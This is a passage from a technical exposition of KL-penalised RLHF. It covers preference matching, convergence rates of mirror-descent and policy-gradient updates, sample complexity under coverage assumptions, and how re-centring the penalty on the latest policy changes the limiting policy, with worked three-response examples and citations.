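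The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any complete response of a hundred tokens has a reference probability that high, so the training code presumably applies the threshold to each token separately. In that case, exact matching holds only among responses in which every token passes.

Xiao and colleagues trained on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. To measure how closely the policy matched the reward model, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence from the policy's relative probabilities for the two responses to the reward model's preference between them. A perfect match gives a divergence of zero. They divided the reward by β, so the target preference depends on β. The table compares ordinary KL training with the best-matching threshold at each setting.

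| Model | β | Best α | Matching divergence, KL → conditional | Perplexity, KL → conditional | Entropy, KL → conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 5.48 → 6.17 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.98 → 1.46 | 4.91 → 5.57 | 1.01 → 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 0.3 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 4.82 → 5.64 | 1.05 → 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 6.81 → 7.08 | 1.85 → 1.71 |
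| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 → 0.97 | 6.71 → 7.21 | 1.79 → 1.41 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 6.64 → 6.78 | 1.84 → 1.57 |

The matching divergence fell in every row. The 29% to 41% improvement that the paper highlights comes from Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1, while the smallest improvement in the table is 13%. The remaining mismatch is still large. Llama-2-7B at β = 1 has a divergence of 1.57, about the same as a policy that is certain of a response only 21% of people prefer.

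The method also lowered entropy in every row, even though its bonus is meant to spread probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses the reference already finds likely. Responses also became about twice as long or more. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, average length rose from 108 tokens to 254.

### Opinion or sentence length?

The evidence for preference collapse in practice comes from a comparison of random pairs of responses. For many prompts, the reference model's relative probability for one response was close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. Xiao and colleagues say the exact cause is unclear, but point to differences in response length.

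A difference in length alone could easily produce such odds. If every token has a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens is 1,024 times as likely as one of 110 tokens, even if both recommend coffee. Two responses of equal length can also differ greatly in probability, because small differences per token multiply. The odds between two exact wordings are therefore weak evidence of which opinion a model tends to express.

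A better test would add up the probabilities of all wordings that express the same opinion. If all the wordings for coffee share one reward and all the wordings for tea share another, the two-response formula applies to the groups, with p₀ as the reference's total probability for coffee. A reference that recommends coffee half the time then causes no bias at β = 1, even if its individual sentences have very unequal probabilities. Xiao and colleagues' matching divergence doesn't group wordings, so it probably overstates the mismatch between opinions.

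Some evidence for skewed opinions doesn't depend on sentence length. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which language models answering multiple-choice survey questions often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. But a small β exaggerates majorities just as a lopsided reference can, so this finding doesn't establish that the reference is the cause.

### Diversity among good answers

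The same formula predicts a loss of variety even when rewards don't depend on people's opinions. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two responses have equal reference probabilities and β is 0.001, a value they describe as common, a response with a reward only 0.1 higher becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. If a program instead gives every correct answer the same reward, weakening the penalty cannot make a rare correct method as likely as a common one, because responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference policy.

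*SAGE* (2026) calls the second effect "low-density suppression", which is slightly misleading because the exact optimum raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. A rare correct answer becomes more likely than before but stays rare relative to other correct answers. This remaining imbalance matters for hard problems, where *Diverse Preference Learning* notes that a model may need several different attempts.

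GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward and leaves the penalty in place. It picks as an anchor z the good response that the reference finds most likely, where "good" means a reward above a chosen threshold. Every good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β ln[π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

In the Gibbs formula, the term MARA adds cancels π₀(y), so all good responses become equally likely. If the reference favours one of two equally good wordings by nine to one, at β = 0.1 the rarer wording gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, which makes the odds even. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA gives higher quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. But its target distribution gives every response above the threshold the same probability, so it discards any preference among them.

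*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to reward maximisation itself and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If training holds that divisor fixed during each update, probabilities settle in proportion to rewards, so rewards of 3 and 2 give a 60 to 40 split. The paper's diagnosis fits the Gibbs formula at small β, where reward differences dominate. At large β, or among equally rewarded answers, the reference policy causes the imbalance.

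### Should a model reproduce the split?

Xiao and colleagues limit their aim to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. An arithmetic question has a correct answer, so a model should not give a wrong one 20% of the time just because 20% of people prefer it.

Even for opinions, a 60 to 40 preference can mean two things. Everyone might slightly prefer coffee and choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always want coffee and 40% always want tea. A single Bradley–Terry reward represents both cases identically. In the first case, a policy that matches the split gives everyone the answer they like less 40% of the time. In the second, it pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users on average, while a policy that always says coffee pleases 60%. The argument for matching in the second case is fairness, since always saying coffee fails the same 40% of people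 every time. A model that asks which drink the person likes, or says that opinion is divided, could do better than either policy. Similarly, the restaurant chain needs an accurate estimate of the split, which a model can state in one answer without randomising its recommendations.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a different standard. It compares the average benefit people get from a method's policy with what they would get from the best policy that is no further from the reference in KL divergence, so a method is not penalized for staying close to the reference. RLHF can still do arbitrarily badly by this standard when the responses in each comparison are correlated samples, so removing the reference's influence would not be enough to represent people well.

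Preference matching also depends on what counts as a separate response. If tea has two equally good wordings and coffee has one, the weights become 60 for coffee and 40 for each wording of tea, so coffee's share drops from 60% to 43% although preferences haven't changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) finds a related weakness in ordinary reward learning, where near-duplicate responses in the data can change the learned rewards, and proposes giving similar responses less weight. The fixed penalty avoids the drop in coffee's share if the reference divides tea's original probability between its two wordings, because the Gibbs policy's total for tea then stays the same.

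## How fast does training approach the fixed-penalty optimum when any policy can be represented?

Training under a fixed penalty moves the policy toward the Gibbs policy. With a tabular policy, known rewards and a list of all possible responses, one could compute the Gibbs policy from its formula in one step. Real algorithms instead make a series of limited changes, because they use only a sample of responses at a time. The tabular case shows how quickly such a series approaches the optimum when every change is exact.

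### An update with two penalties

Ziegler and colleagues' training combined a fixed penalty with a limit on each update. An idealised version of that combination uses two KL terms, one toward the reference and one toward the previous policy:

πₜ₊₁ maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₜ)

The step size η is a positive number, and a larger η lets each update move further. The argument that gave the Gibbs policy applies again. At the optimum, r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − (1/η) ln[π(y)/πₜ(y)] must be the same for every response. Multiplying by η and collecting the terms in ln π(y) gives

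(1 + ηβ) ln πₜ₊₁(y) = ln πₜ(y) + ηβ ln π₀(y) + η r(y) + constant

so the new policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [πₜ(y) π₀(y)^(ηβ) exp(η r(y))]^(1/(1+ηβ))

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to 1. The last two factors in the brackets are the Gibbs policy raised to the power ηβ, apart from a constant. Each update is therefore a weighted geometric mean of the previous policy and the Gibbs policy. For any two responses, call the difference between the current policy's log-odds and the Gibbs policy's log-odds the error. Then

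errorₜ₊₁ = errorₜ / (1 + ηβ)

After t updates, the error is the initial error divided by (1 + ηβ)ᵗ. This is linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. It is also last-iterate convergence, since it applies to the current policy without any averaging.

The update is a form of mirror descent, which Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced in 1983. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the general version, which keeps the regulariser (here the fixed penalty) in each step and adds a divergence from the previous iterate.

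In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5 and η = 2, each update halves the error in the log-odds. The log-odds of C against A start at −4.5 and rise to −3.5, −3.0 and −2.75 over three updates, approaching the optimum of −2.5. The probability of C rises from 0.010 to 0.025, 0.039 and 0.049, approaching 0.061. The gap in the penalised objective shrinks faster, from 0.044 to 0.015, 0.0045 and 0.0012. Near the optimum, it shrinks by a factor of almost 4 per update because it is roughly proportional to the square of the error.

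When training starts at the reference, the policy after t updates is a Gibbs policy with a larger penalty strength, β/(1 − (1 + ηβ)⁻ᵗ). In the example, the strength is 1, 0.67 and 0.57 after one, two and three updates. Stopping exact training early therefore has the same effect as using a stronger penalty.

### Faster convergence to a nearer target

For a given step size, a larger β makes the error shrink faster but moves the target further from the reward maximiser. The table shows the expected reward in the example with η = 2, starting from the reference policy's 0.055.

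| Updates | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.135 | 0.146 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.275 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.730 | 0.882 |
| 10 | 0.161 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| Limit | 0.161 | 0.968 | 0.9998 |

At β = 0.5, the log-odds of C against A come within 0.1 of their target after five updates. This takes 26 updates at β = 0.1 and 56 at β = 0.05. Yet the run with the smallest β has the highest expected reward in every row. After ten updates at β = 0.05, 39% of the initial error remains, but the policy's expected reward is already 0.990, which the other two runs never reach.

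When exact updates start at the reference and use the same η, a stronger penalty never gives higher expected reward after the same number of updates. After t updates, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(mₜ r(y)), where mₜ is the sum of η/(1 + ηβ)ᵏ for k from 1 to t. A larger β makes every term of that sum smaller, and expected reward never falls as mₜ rises. A stronger penalty does reach its own optimum sooner, because that optimum is closer to the reference.

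The faster contraction is useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose an earlier fault has left the odds of C against A lower than the reference's by a factor of e²⁰. After five updates at β = 0.5, those odds are 3.7 times the reference's. At β = 0.05 they are still less than a hundredth of the reference's, and that run doesn't move ahead until the ninth update. The penalty also limits the build-up of mistakes. If each update misjudges a reward difference by up to δ, the resulting log-odds error never settles above δ/β, whereas with β = 0 mistakes in the same direction could add ηδ at every update. (With β = 0 the fixed target also disappears, which is the case of the re-centred penalty.)

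### Problems with many steps

The analysis so far treats a whole response as one action. Reinforcement learning theory usually works with Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each action earns a reward and changes the state. For a language model, the state could be the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action the next token. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) gives a common framework for MDPs with a penalty on the policy, called a regulariser. The framework assumes that the regulariser is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some parabola, so each state has a single best policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) presents the framework with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead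 counts γᵏ as much as an immediate one.

The framework replaces the value of the best action with the best achievable trade-off between value and penalty. For a KL penalty, this trade-off equals β ln Z, with each action's expected future value in place of its reward. Geist and colleagues use the framework to track how errors spread through several algorithms, including trust region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO, and connect these algorithms to mirror descent. O'Donoghue (2022) derives a many-step version of the identity relating the objective gap to the KL divergence from the optimum in *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*.

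*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gave explicit rates. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than how much its parameters change. The paper adds an entropy bonus with weight β, which is equivalent to a fixed KL penalty toward a uniform reference. In a one-step problem, the update is exactly the two-penalty update above with learning rate h = η/(1 + ηβ), and the error factor is 1 − hβ = 1/(1 + ηβ).

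Their main theorem extends this to finite discounted MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes a tabular policy, exact values for every action at every step, and a learning rate h of at most (1 − γ)/β. The errors in the log-probabilities then shrink in proportion to (1 − hβ)ᵗ, so reaching accuracy ε takes about (1/(hβ)) ln(1/ε) updates. If the values are slightly wrong, the log-probability errors shrink at the same rate until they reach a level proportional to the errors in the values.

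This is convergence to the regularised optimum, and Cen and colleagues warn against reading it as convergence to the highest reward. Their bound on the reward shortfall is β ln|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. In a one-step problem with a uniform reference, this equals the earlier bound β ln(1/π₀(y\*)). To bring the shortfall below ε, they make β proportional to ε. With a fixed learning rate, the number of updates then grows like (1/ε) ln(1/ε), which is no better than the 1/ε that Agarwal and colleagues proved for natural policy gradient without regularisation. For someone who only wants reward, reducing the bias by shrinking β therefore cancels the gain in speed.

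At the largest permitted learning rate, (1 − γ)/β, however, a weak penalty does not slow convergence, because the error factor is γ whatever the value of β. In a one-step problem γ is zero, so a single update at this rate reaches the Gibbs policy. Lin (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent*, points to earlier work in which linear convergence comes from exponentially growing step sizes, not from the regularisation terms. The slow convergence at small β in these theorems is therefore partly due to small steps, which algorithms use when their estimates are unreliable.

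### Ordinary gradients and rare responses

The two-penalty update changes log-odds by an amount that depends on reward, however rare the responses are. Ordinary gradient ascent does not. A softmax policy stores one number, a logit, for each response and makes the probability proportional to the logit's exponential. The derivative of expected reward with respect to a response's logit is

π(y) [r(y) − E[r]]

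so a rare response gets a weak push even if its reward is high. At the reference in the example, the derivative is 0.040 for B and only 0.009 for C. Gradient ascent starts by raising B's logit more than four times as fast as C's, although C has twice the reward.

In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) measured how much the starting probabilities can slow gradient ascent. They used three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, gradient ascent was close to the optimum after 100 steps. Starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it, because the best action was rare and its reward was only about 0.1 above the average.

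They prove that, without regularisation, the reward shortfall falls like 1/t for tabular policies with exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1 and a suitably small step size. The constant is 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. A matching lower bound rules out a faster rate in t for the step sizes they consider. Their theorem for MDPs also requires the initial distribution to include every state, but even then c can be tiny. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) stresses this weakness, and Cen and colleagues cite an MDP on which the method takes time exponential in the number of states.

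With an entropy bonus, Mei and colleagues prove linear convergence to the regularised optimum under the same assumptions. In the one-step case, each update multiplies the error by at most

1 − hβ × (smallest probability of any action)

This smallest probability can be very small, although the bonus keeps it above zero by keeping every action possible. For the three rewards above, with β = 0.1 and h = 0.1, it is about 0.00009 at the optimum. The guaranteed improvement per step is then less than one part in a million, compared with 1% for natural policy gradient. Actual progress can be faster than the guarantee. For a language model, the smallest probability of a complete response is so close to zero that the guarantee is useless in practice.

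Mei and colleagues also look for ways to keep the speed without the bias. One way is to train with the bonus until the best action is also the most likely, then switch the bonus off. The shortfall then shrinks like 1/t, with a constant that no longer depends on the starting policy. However, their bound for the first phase grows like e^(1/β), a factor of about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Another way is to reduce β gradually, in proportion to 1/ln t, but they prove only a partial result for that schedule.

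### When the rewards must be learned

In RLHF the rewards have to be estimated from human judgements, so the number of judgements matters as much as the number of updates. With a fixed penalty, small errors in these estimates have less effect on the objective. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, and the first is better by 0.1, but the data make the second look very slightly better. Without a penalty, the learner always gives the second response and loses 0.1 in expected reward. With β = 0.5, the learner splits its answers almost evenly, while the Gibbs policy for the true rewards would split them 55 to 45. The learner's penalised objective is then only 0.0025 below the optimum. If the true difference and the estimation error are both half as large, the loss without a penalty halves to 0.05, but the gap in the penalised objective falls to about a quarter of its size,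 0.0006.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turn this difference into a theorem. A contextual bandit is a problem in which the learner sees a context (here a prompt), takes one action and observes a noisy reward. If Δ(y) is the error in the estimated reward, the policy π̂ that is optimal for the estimate satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) E[Δ(y)²]

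where the expectation is over the Gibbs policy for some mixture of the true and estimated rewards. With n observations, the squared error typically falls like 1/n. Reaching a gap of ε then takes on the order of 1/(βε) observations. When the loss is proportional to the error itself, which falls like 1/√n, it takes on the order of 1/ε².

According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier analyses of the same penalised objective, including those of Xiong and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues in 2024, still gave a bound of roughly 1/ε². The usual proof compares the two policies' objectives under the estimated reward and drops the difference, because π̂ must score at least as high. The remaining terms are linear in the reward error, so the curvature of the KL penalty never enters the result.

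The saving depends on β being large compared with ε. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(βε) is 10,000 and 1/ε² is 1,000,000, before multiplying by the factors the two bounds share. If β is smaller than ε, 1/(βε) is the larger number and the penalty saves nothing. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that scales with the smaller of the two expressions, so no algorithm can scale better on the hardest problems.

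The upper bound assumes that rewards are bounded, that the learner's reward class contains the true reward function (realisability), and that the learner can compute the Gibbs policy exactly for any reward function in the class. The rate is the same for pairwise comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, but the constant grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards.

### Coverage

The theorem also requires the reference to produce informative data. Zhao and colleagues define a coverage coefficient D² such that the squared difference between any two reward functions in the class on any single response is at most D² times their average squared difference over responses from the reference. If D² is small, two reward functions that agree on typical reference responses cannot differ much on unusual ones.

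If the rewards of A, B and C could take any values, two reward functions might differ only on C. The reference produces C 1% of the time, so D² would be 100. If two reward functions could differ only on one exact wording with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, D² would be at least e¹⁰⁰. Coverage of long responses is therefore plausible only if the reward model generalises from one wording to another. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, a well-chosen reference can reduce D² to the order of d.

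Their algorithm collects data in two rounds. It first draws responses from the reference, estimates the reward and computes the corresponding Gibbs policy. It then draws more responses from that intermediate policy and fits the reward again on all the data. The total is on the order of

D²/β² + 1/(βε)

The first round needs D²/β² observations to bring every reward error below β. The intermediate policy then gives good responses the right probability to within a constant factor, so the second round collects data on the responses that matter for the final policy. Coverage therefore adds to the number of observations needed instead of multiplying it. Another condition applies to every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference, and limits how much more likely such a policy can make a response than the reference does. Under that condition, the coverage coefficient multiplies 1/(βε).

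Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, obtain a slower rate for the same objective. They assume that the rewards of responses to the training prompts are known, so the uncertainty comes only from having n prompts. With a linear reward and a weaker form of coverage, they bound the objective gap by a multiple of 1/√n, up to logarithms, so roughly 1/ε² prompts suffice for a gap of ε. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be faster. They also show that if the prompts are varied enough to cover every direction in feature space, training exactly recovers the true parameters once n passes a threshold.

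### From the penalised objective back to reward

All these guarantees compare the learned policy with the Gibbs policy. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explicitly measure regret (the loss accumulated during learning) against the Gibbs policy rather than the policy with the highest reward. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the learner would reach an expected reward of only 0.16 even with unlimited data.

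A guarantee on reward has to include the bias. If the learned policy's objective is within ε of the optimum, the bound for the Gibbs policy carries over with ε added:

r_max − E[r] ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y\*)) + ε

To guarantee a total shortfall of at most s, one can limit each of the two parts of the shortfall to s/2. Then ε is s/2, β is s/(2 ln(1/π₀(y\*))), and the leading term 1/(βε) becomes 4 ln(1/π₀(y\*))/s². It again grows as 1/s², as the number of updates did when Cen and colleagues reduced β along with ε.

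This calculation covers the worst case. When the best response is clearly better than the others, a moderate β can leave far less shortfall than the bound allows, as in the example at β = 0.1. A developer who wants the Gibbs policy for its own sake, as Korbak and colleagues recommend, also gets the full statistical benefit. But even that benefit depends on realisability, which means that some reward function in the class matches the true one. Otherwise, some error remains however much data the learner collects, and Hong and colleagues add a term for it to their regret bound.

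## What changes when the penalty is re-centred on the latest policy?

A fixed penalty leaves some bias toward the reference however long training runs. If an algorithm drops that penalty and keeps only the proximal term, each step becomes

πₖ₊₁ maximises E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ πₖ)

and the solution then serves as the reference for the next step. Here β is the strength of the proximal term and k counts the steps. As before, suppose that the policy is tabular, the rewards are known and every step is exact.

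### Many steps equal one weaker penalty

Each step has the same form as the fixed-penalty problem, so its solution is a Gibbs policy with πₖ in place of π₀:

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ πₖ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Liu gives this formula with advantages instead of rewards. The two versions agree, because a response's reward and its advantage differ by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and that amount cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The first step multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), the second step multiplies by the same factor again, and after k steps

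πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is also the Gibbs policy for a single fixed penalty of strength β/k toward the starting policy.

In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, five steps at β = 0.5 raise the probability of C from 0.01 to 0.061, then 0.259, 0.598, 0.837 and 0.939. A and B end at 0.004 and 0.057. One fixed penalty with β = 0.1 gives exactly the same final probabilities.

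Each step in this sequence moves the policy by at most about 0.30 nats, and the five divergences sum to 0.91 nats, but the final policy is 4.22 nats from the starting policy. KL divergences don't add up along a path, so the divergence can be small at every step even when the final policy is far from the starting one.

The number of steps therefore sets the effective penalty strength, as β does under a fixed penalty. Re-centring once, between two exact solves, halves that strength. Stopping after any finite number of steps leaves some pull toward the starting policy.

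Taking several steps can make a policy easier to reach with samples, even if one weak penalty gives the same policy. At β = 0.1, sampling from the starting policy and discarding some of the results takes about 94 draws for each response kept. If the model can reproduce each intermediate policy before the next step begins, the five steps take about 6.1, 4.3, 2.3, 1.4 and 1.1 draws per response kept. Their product is again about 94, but the total number of draws depends on their sum, which is about 15.

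### How quickly the shortfall closes

Replacing β with β/k in the fixed-penalty bound limits the reward shortfall after k steps, where y\* is again a best response:

r_max − E[r] ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y\*)) / k, with the expectation over πₖ

A second proof works directly with the steps. In one step, the log-probability of y\* changes by r_max/β − ln Zₖ, where Zₖ is the step's normalising constant. The best value of that step's objective is β ln Zₖ, which equals the new policy's expected reward minus a nonnegative penalty. Hence

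r_max − E[r] ≤ β [ln πₖ₊₁(y\*) − ln πₖ(y\*)], with the expectation over πₖ₊₁

Adding these inequalities over k steps cancels the intermediate logarithms, so the shortfalls of all k policies sum to at most β ln(1/π₀(y\*)). Expected reward never falls from one step to the next, because keeping the old policy incurs no penalty and the new policy must do at least as well. The last shortfall is therefore no larger than the average, which gives the factor 1/k. In the example, the first five shortfalls sum to 1.82, below the bound of 2.30.

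| Steps at β = 0.5 | Equivalent fixed penalty | Expected reward | Shortfall | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.23 |

Once C is likely, each step divides the odds of B against C by about 2.7, so the shortfall shrinks much faster than 1/k, as it does under a fixed penalty with a small β. The bound describes the early phase better, when the best response is still rare. If the best response has a starting probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0, its probability at β = 0.5 reaches 50% after 50 steps but is still only e⁻⁵⁰ after 25. An exact update raises the probability even when it is this small, but an algorithm that learns from samples would almost certainly never have sampled that response, and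 could make progress only if its reward estimates carried over from other responses.

The penalty strength can also change between steps. If it is β₁ in the first step, β₂ in the second and so on, the exponents 1/β₁, 1/β₂, … add up, and the equivalent fixed strength is 1 divided by their sum. Halving β at every step makes that sum grow exponentially, so the bound shrinks exponentially, but the penalty also constrains the policy less with each step.

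### Tasks with a checkable answer

When correct answers earn 1 and all others 0, each exact step adds 1/β to the log-odds of success, as Bai and colleagues show. If p₀ is the starting success rate on a prompt, then after k steps

log-odds of success = ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] + k/β

At β = 0.2, a success rate of 0.1% rises to at most 13% under a fixed penalty, whereas re-centring raises it to 96% after the second step and 99.97% after the third. Hard prompts therefore catch up with easier ones. The number of steps needed to reach 50% is β times the initial log-odds of failure, rounded up, which gives three steps for a starting rate of one in a million.

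The bound from Bai and colleagues' analysis avoids the dependence on p₀ by comparing the success rate with that of another policy. If the other policy's success rate on each prompt is at most C times the starting policy's, then β ln(3C/ε) exact steps, rounded up, bring the success rate to within ε of that policy's rate or above it. One natural comparison policy draws N answers from the starting model and keeps a correct one if there is any. It succeeds at most N times as often as a single draw, so C = N. For N = 16, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.3, three steps are enough on every prompt, because drawing 16 answers also rarely succeeds on a prompt that the model almost never solves.

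### What the starting policy still decides

Like a fixed penalty, re-centring can amplify a very rare answer but cannot introduce one with zero starting probability.

Answers with equal reward also keep their starting proportions, however many steps the run takes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into two parts, which explains why. For a task with correct and incorrect answers, the first part compares the total probability of each group under the trained policy with its total under the reference. The second is the divergence within each group, weighted by that group's probability under the trained policy. Changing the proportions among correct answers adds to the penalty without earning more reward, so an exact step never changes them, whichever policy serves as the reference.

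The sequence therefore converges to the starting policy restricted to the best responses, which is also the limit under a fixed penalty as β approaches zero. Among the policies that attain the highest reward, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

Re-centring separates nearly tied responses more slowly. Suppose one response's reward is only 0.01 lower than another's. At β = 0.5, five steps change their odds by about 10%, but 500 steps change them by a factor of about 22,000. Exact re-centring eventually removes any response that is even slightly worse than the best. This is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues warned about, and it happens gradually even though every step includes a KL penalty.

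### Three ways to use the latest policy

An algorithm can replace the reference with the latest policy, keep the fixed penalty and add a proximal term, or use a blend of the original reference and the latest policy as the new reference. We can see where each design leads by finding its fixed points, the policies that an update leaves unchanged.

Under complete replacement, a fixed point satisfies π(y) ∝ π(y) exp(r(y)/β), which requires all responses with positive probability to have the same reward. A policy that always answers A is therefore also a fixed point, although its reward is zero. This fixed point is unstable, because any small probability of answering C would grow relative to that of A by a factor of e² at each step. A run that starts with positive probability on every response approaches the reward maximiser described above. In training recipes, this replacement is called a reference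 reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that it improved RLHF on a summarisation task.

The two-penalty update combines a proximal term of strength 1/η with a fixed penalty of strength β. Each step divides the policy's log-odds error relative to the Gibbs policy of strength β by 1 + ηβ. Only a policy with zero error stays unchanged, so the fixed point is that Gibbs policy for any step size η.

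The blended design uses a geometric mixture as its reference, proportional to π₀(y)^(1−α) πₖ(y)^α with α between 0 and 1. One step gives

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−α) πₖ(y)^α exp(r(y)/β)

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, derive this update, using α for the weight on the starting model, which is 1 − α here. At a fixed point, dividing by π(y)^α leaves π(y)^(1−α) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−α) exp(r(y)/β), and therefore

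π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/[(1 − α)β])

This is the Gibbs policy for a fixed penalty of strength (1 − α)β. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the strength is 0.1, so the mixture converges to the policy that complete replacement reaches after five steps. Complete replacement then continues toward the reward maximiser.

| Design | Penalty in each step | Limit from a start with every response possible | Factor on old log-odds errors per step | Limiting expected reward in the example |
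|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete replacement | β KL(π ‖ πₖ) | Reward maximiser | 1 | 1 |
| Proximal term beside a fixed penalty | β KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₖ) | Gibbs policy of strength β | 1/(1 + ηβ) | 0.16 |
| Geometric mixture | β KL(π ‖ mixture of π₀ and πₖ) | Gibbs policy of strength (1 − α)β | α | 0.97 |

The example uses β = 0.5 throughout and α = 0.8 for the mixture.

The last two rows look like different methods but are the same method with different bookkeeping. He and colleagues prove for this pair the same identity that holds for several fixed references:

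β KL(π ‖ mixture) = (1 − α)β KL(π ‖ π₀) + αβ KL(π ‖ πₖ) + constant

At α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the mixture is therefore a fixed penalty of strength 0.1 plus a proximal term of strength 0.4. Its limit is closer to the reward maximiser only because the fixed penalty has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1. Splitting one β between two reference policies weakens the fixed penalty, whereas adding a proximal term to an existing objective leaves it unchanged. Comparing the two designs at the same β can therefore make a weaker penalty look like a better algorithm.

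He and colleagues argue that the moving mixture lets training reach high-reward responses to which the starting policy gives too little probability. With exact steps, a smaller fixed penalty would reach the same responses. No design can improve on the Gibbs policies' trade-off between reward and divergence from π₀, because a policy that earned more reward than a Gibbs policy at the same divergence would also score higher on the penalised objective, which the Gibbs policy already maximises. When He and colleagues find a better trade-off than PPO in training, the gain must therefore come from how the algorithm reaches its target with limited samples and computation.

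Their own algorithm takes the steps by supervised fine-tuning. It draws responses from the latest policy and trains the model to imitate them, weighting each response by [π₀(y)/πₖ(y)]^(1−α) times exp(advantage/β). The first factor gives less weight to responses that have become much more likely than they were at the start.

### When rewards are misjudged

Real steps rely on estimates. Suppose that step j uses a reward that is wrong by eⱼ(y) but is otherwise exact. The errors enter the exponent in the same way as the rewards, so after k steps

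πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k [r(y) + ē(y)]/β), where ē(y) is the average of the k errors

The policy is the one that exact training would produce if the reward were off by the average error. The bound on the shortfall becomes

r_max − E[r] ≤ β ln(1/π₀(y\*))/k + 2 max|ē(y)|

*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) established this averaging effect for problems with many decisions. It studies approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of each action's long-run value, and shows that a KL penalty toward the previous policy implicitly averages these estimates. In the paper's performance bound, errors average out instead of accumulating. The bound also grows linearly with the horizon, roughly the number of decisions over which rewards matter, while earlier bounds grew with its square.

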